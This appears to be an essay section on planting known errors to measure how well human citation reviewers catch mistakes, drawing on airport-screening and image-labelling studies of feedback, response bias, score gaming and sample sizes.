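The guidance concerns AI decisions about people, so it would rarely apply to citations. More guidance may follow, as the ICO (2026) has drafted some on automated decisions. In its impact assessment from May, the ICO notes that organisations have not consistently made human involvement meaningful.

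Routinely planting errors may also help reviewers catch natural ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays with a T, followed by feedback, raised detection in the ordinary displays without a noticeable rise in false alarms. But in a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Planting only invented references may therefore do little to help reviewers notice overstated findings.

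Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. A third of the images had known answers and gave feedback. The rest were ordinary images, of which 20% showed a cancerous cell. When the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but also raised more false alarms. That looks like a change in response bias, which can still be useful when misses are especially harmful. But a team's results under monitoring may then not hold once the planting stops. Adding a second reviewer is another way to catch more errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

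Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. Over the four years at the European airport, the average hit rate rose and the scores distinguished less well between screeners. The number of planted images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have improved or may have come to know the images, and it isn't possible to tell which from the records. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. A citation team can do better by never showing a reviewer the same error twice and by varying who writes the errors.

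Immediate feedback can lead reviewers to dismiss real errors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the threat wasn't planted. Similarly, a citation reviewer might strike out the opioid claim, then restore it when the software shows that nobody planted an error there. The software should therefore not reveal whether an error was planted until someone has checked the reviewer's rejection against the source.

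Reviewers can meet targets without checking citations carefully. They can satisfy a minimum review time by leaving the source open unread, or an expected rejection rate of 10% by rejecting every tenth citation. A bonus for catching planted errors encourages them to reject anything slightly doubtful, unless false rejections count against them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted threats, and these scores usually count only the threats caught. The European airport's system also counted rejected bags without a planted threat, but many of those held oversized bottles or unseparated electronics, so the count didn't measure false alarms. Citation teams have an advantage because they can include citations known to be correct and score both missed errors and false rejections.

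Reviewers' goodwill may be the hardest thing to keep when errors are planted. Checking 20 planted errors at three minutes each takes an hour that a reviewer could have spent on real citations, and she may feel that her employer is trying to catch her out. If she starts to assume every bad citation is a test, she may stop telling colleagues about the natural errors she finds. Asking for consent, saying roughly how many errors to expect and reporting results only for the team as a whole should help, and these steps also reduce the incentive to game the scores.

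Despite these problems, a small programme is probably worth running when a missed error could affect patients, because a team can't tell from override rates and review times how many wrong citations reviewers catch. If ten reviewers each get ten planted errors over three months, the team has 100 decisions on known errors. With a ρ of 0.1, a detection rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The team couldn't reliably detect a small decline, but it would notice a fall from 75% to 50%.
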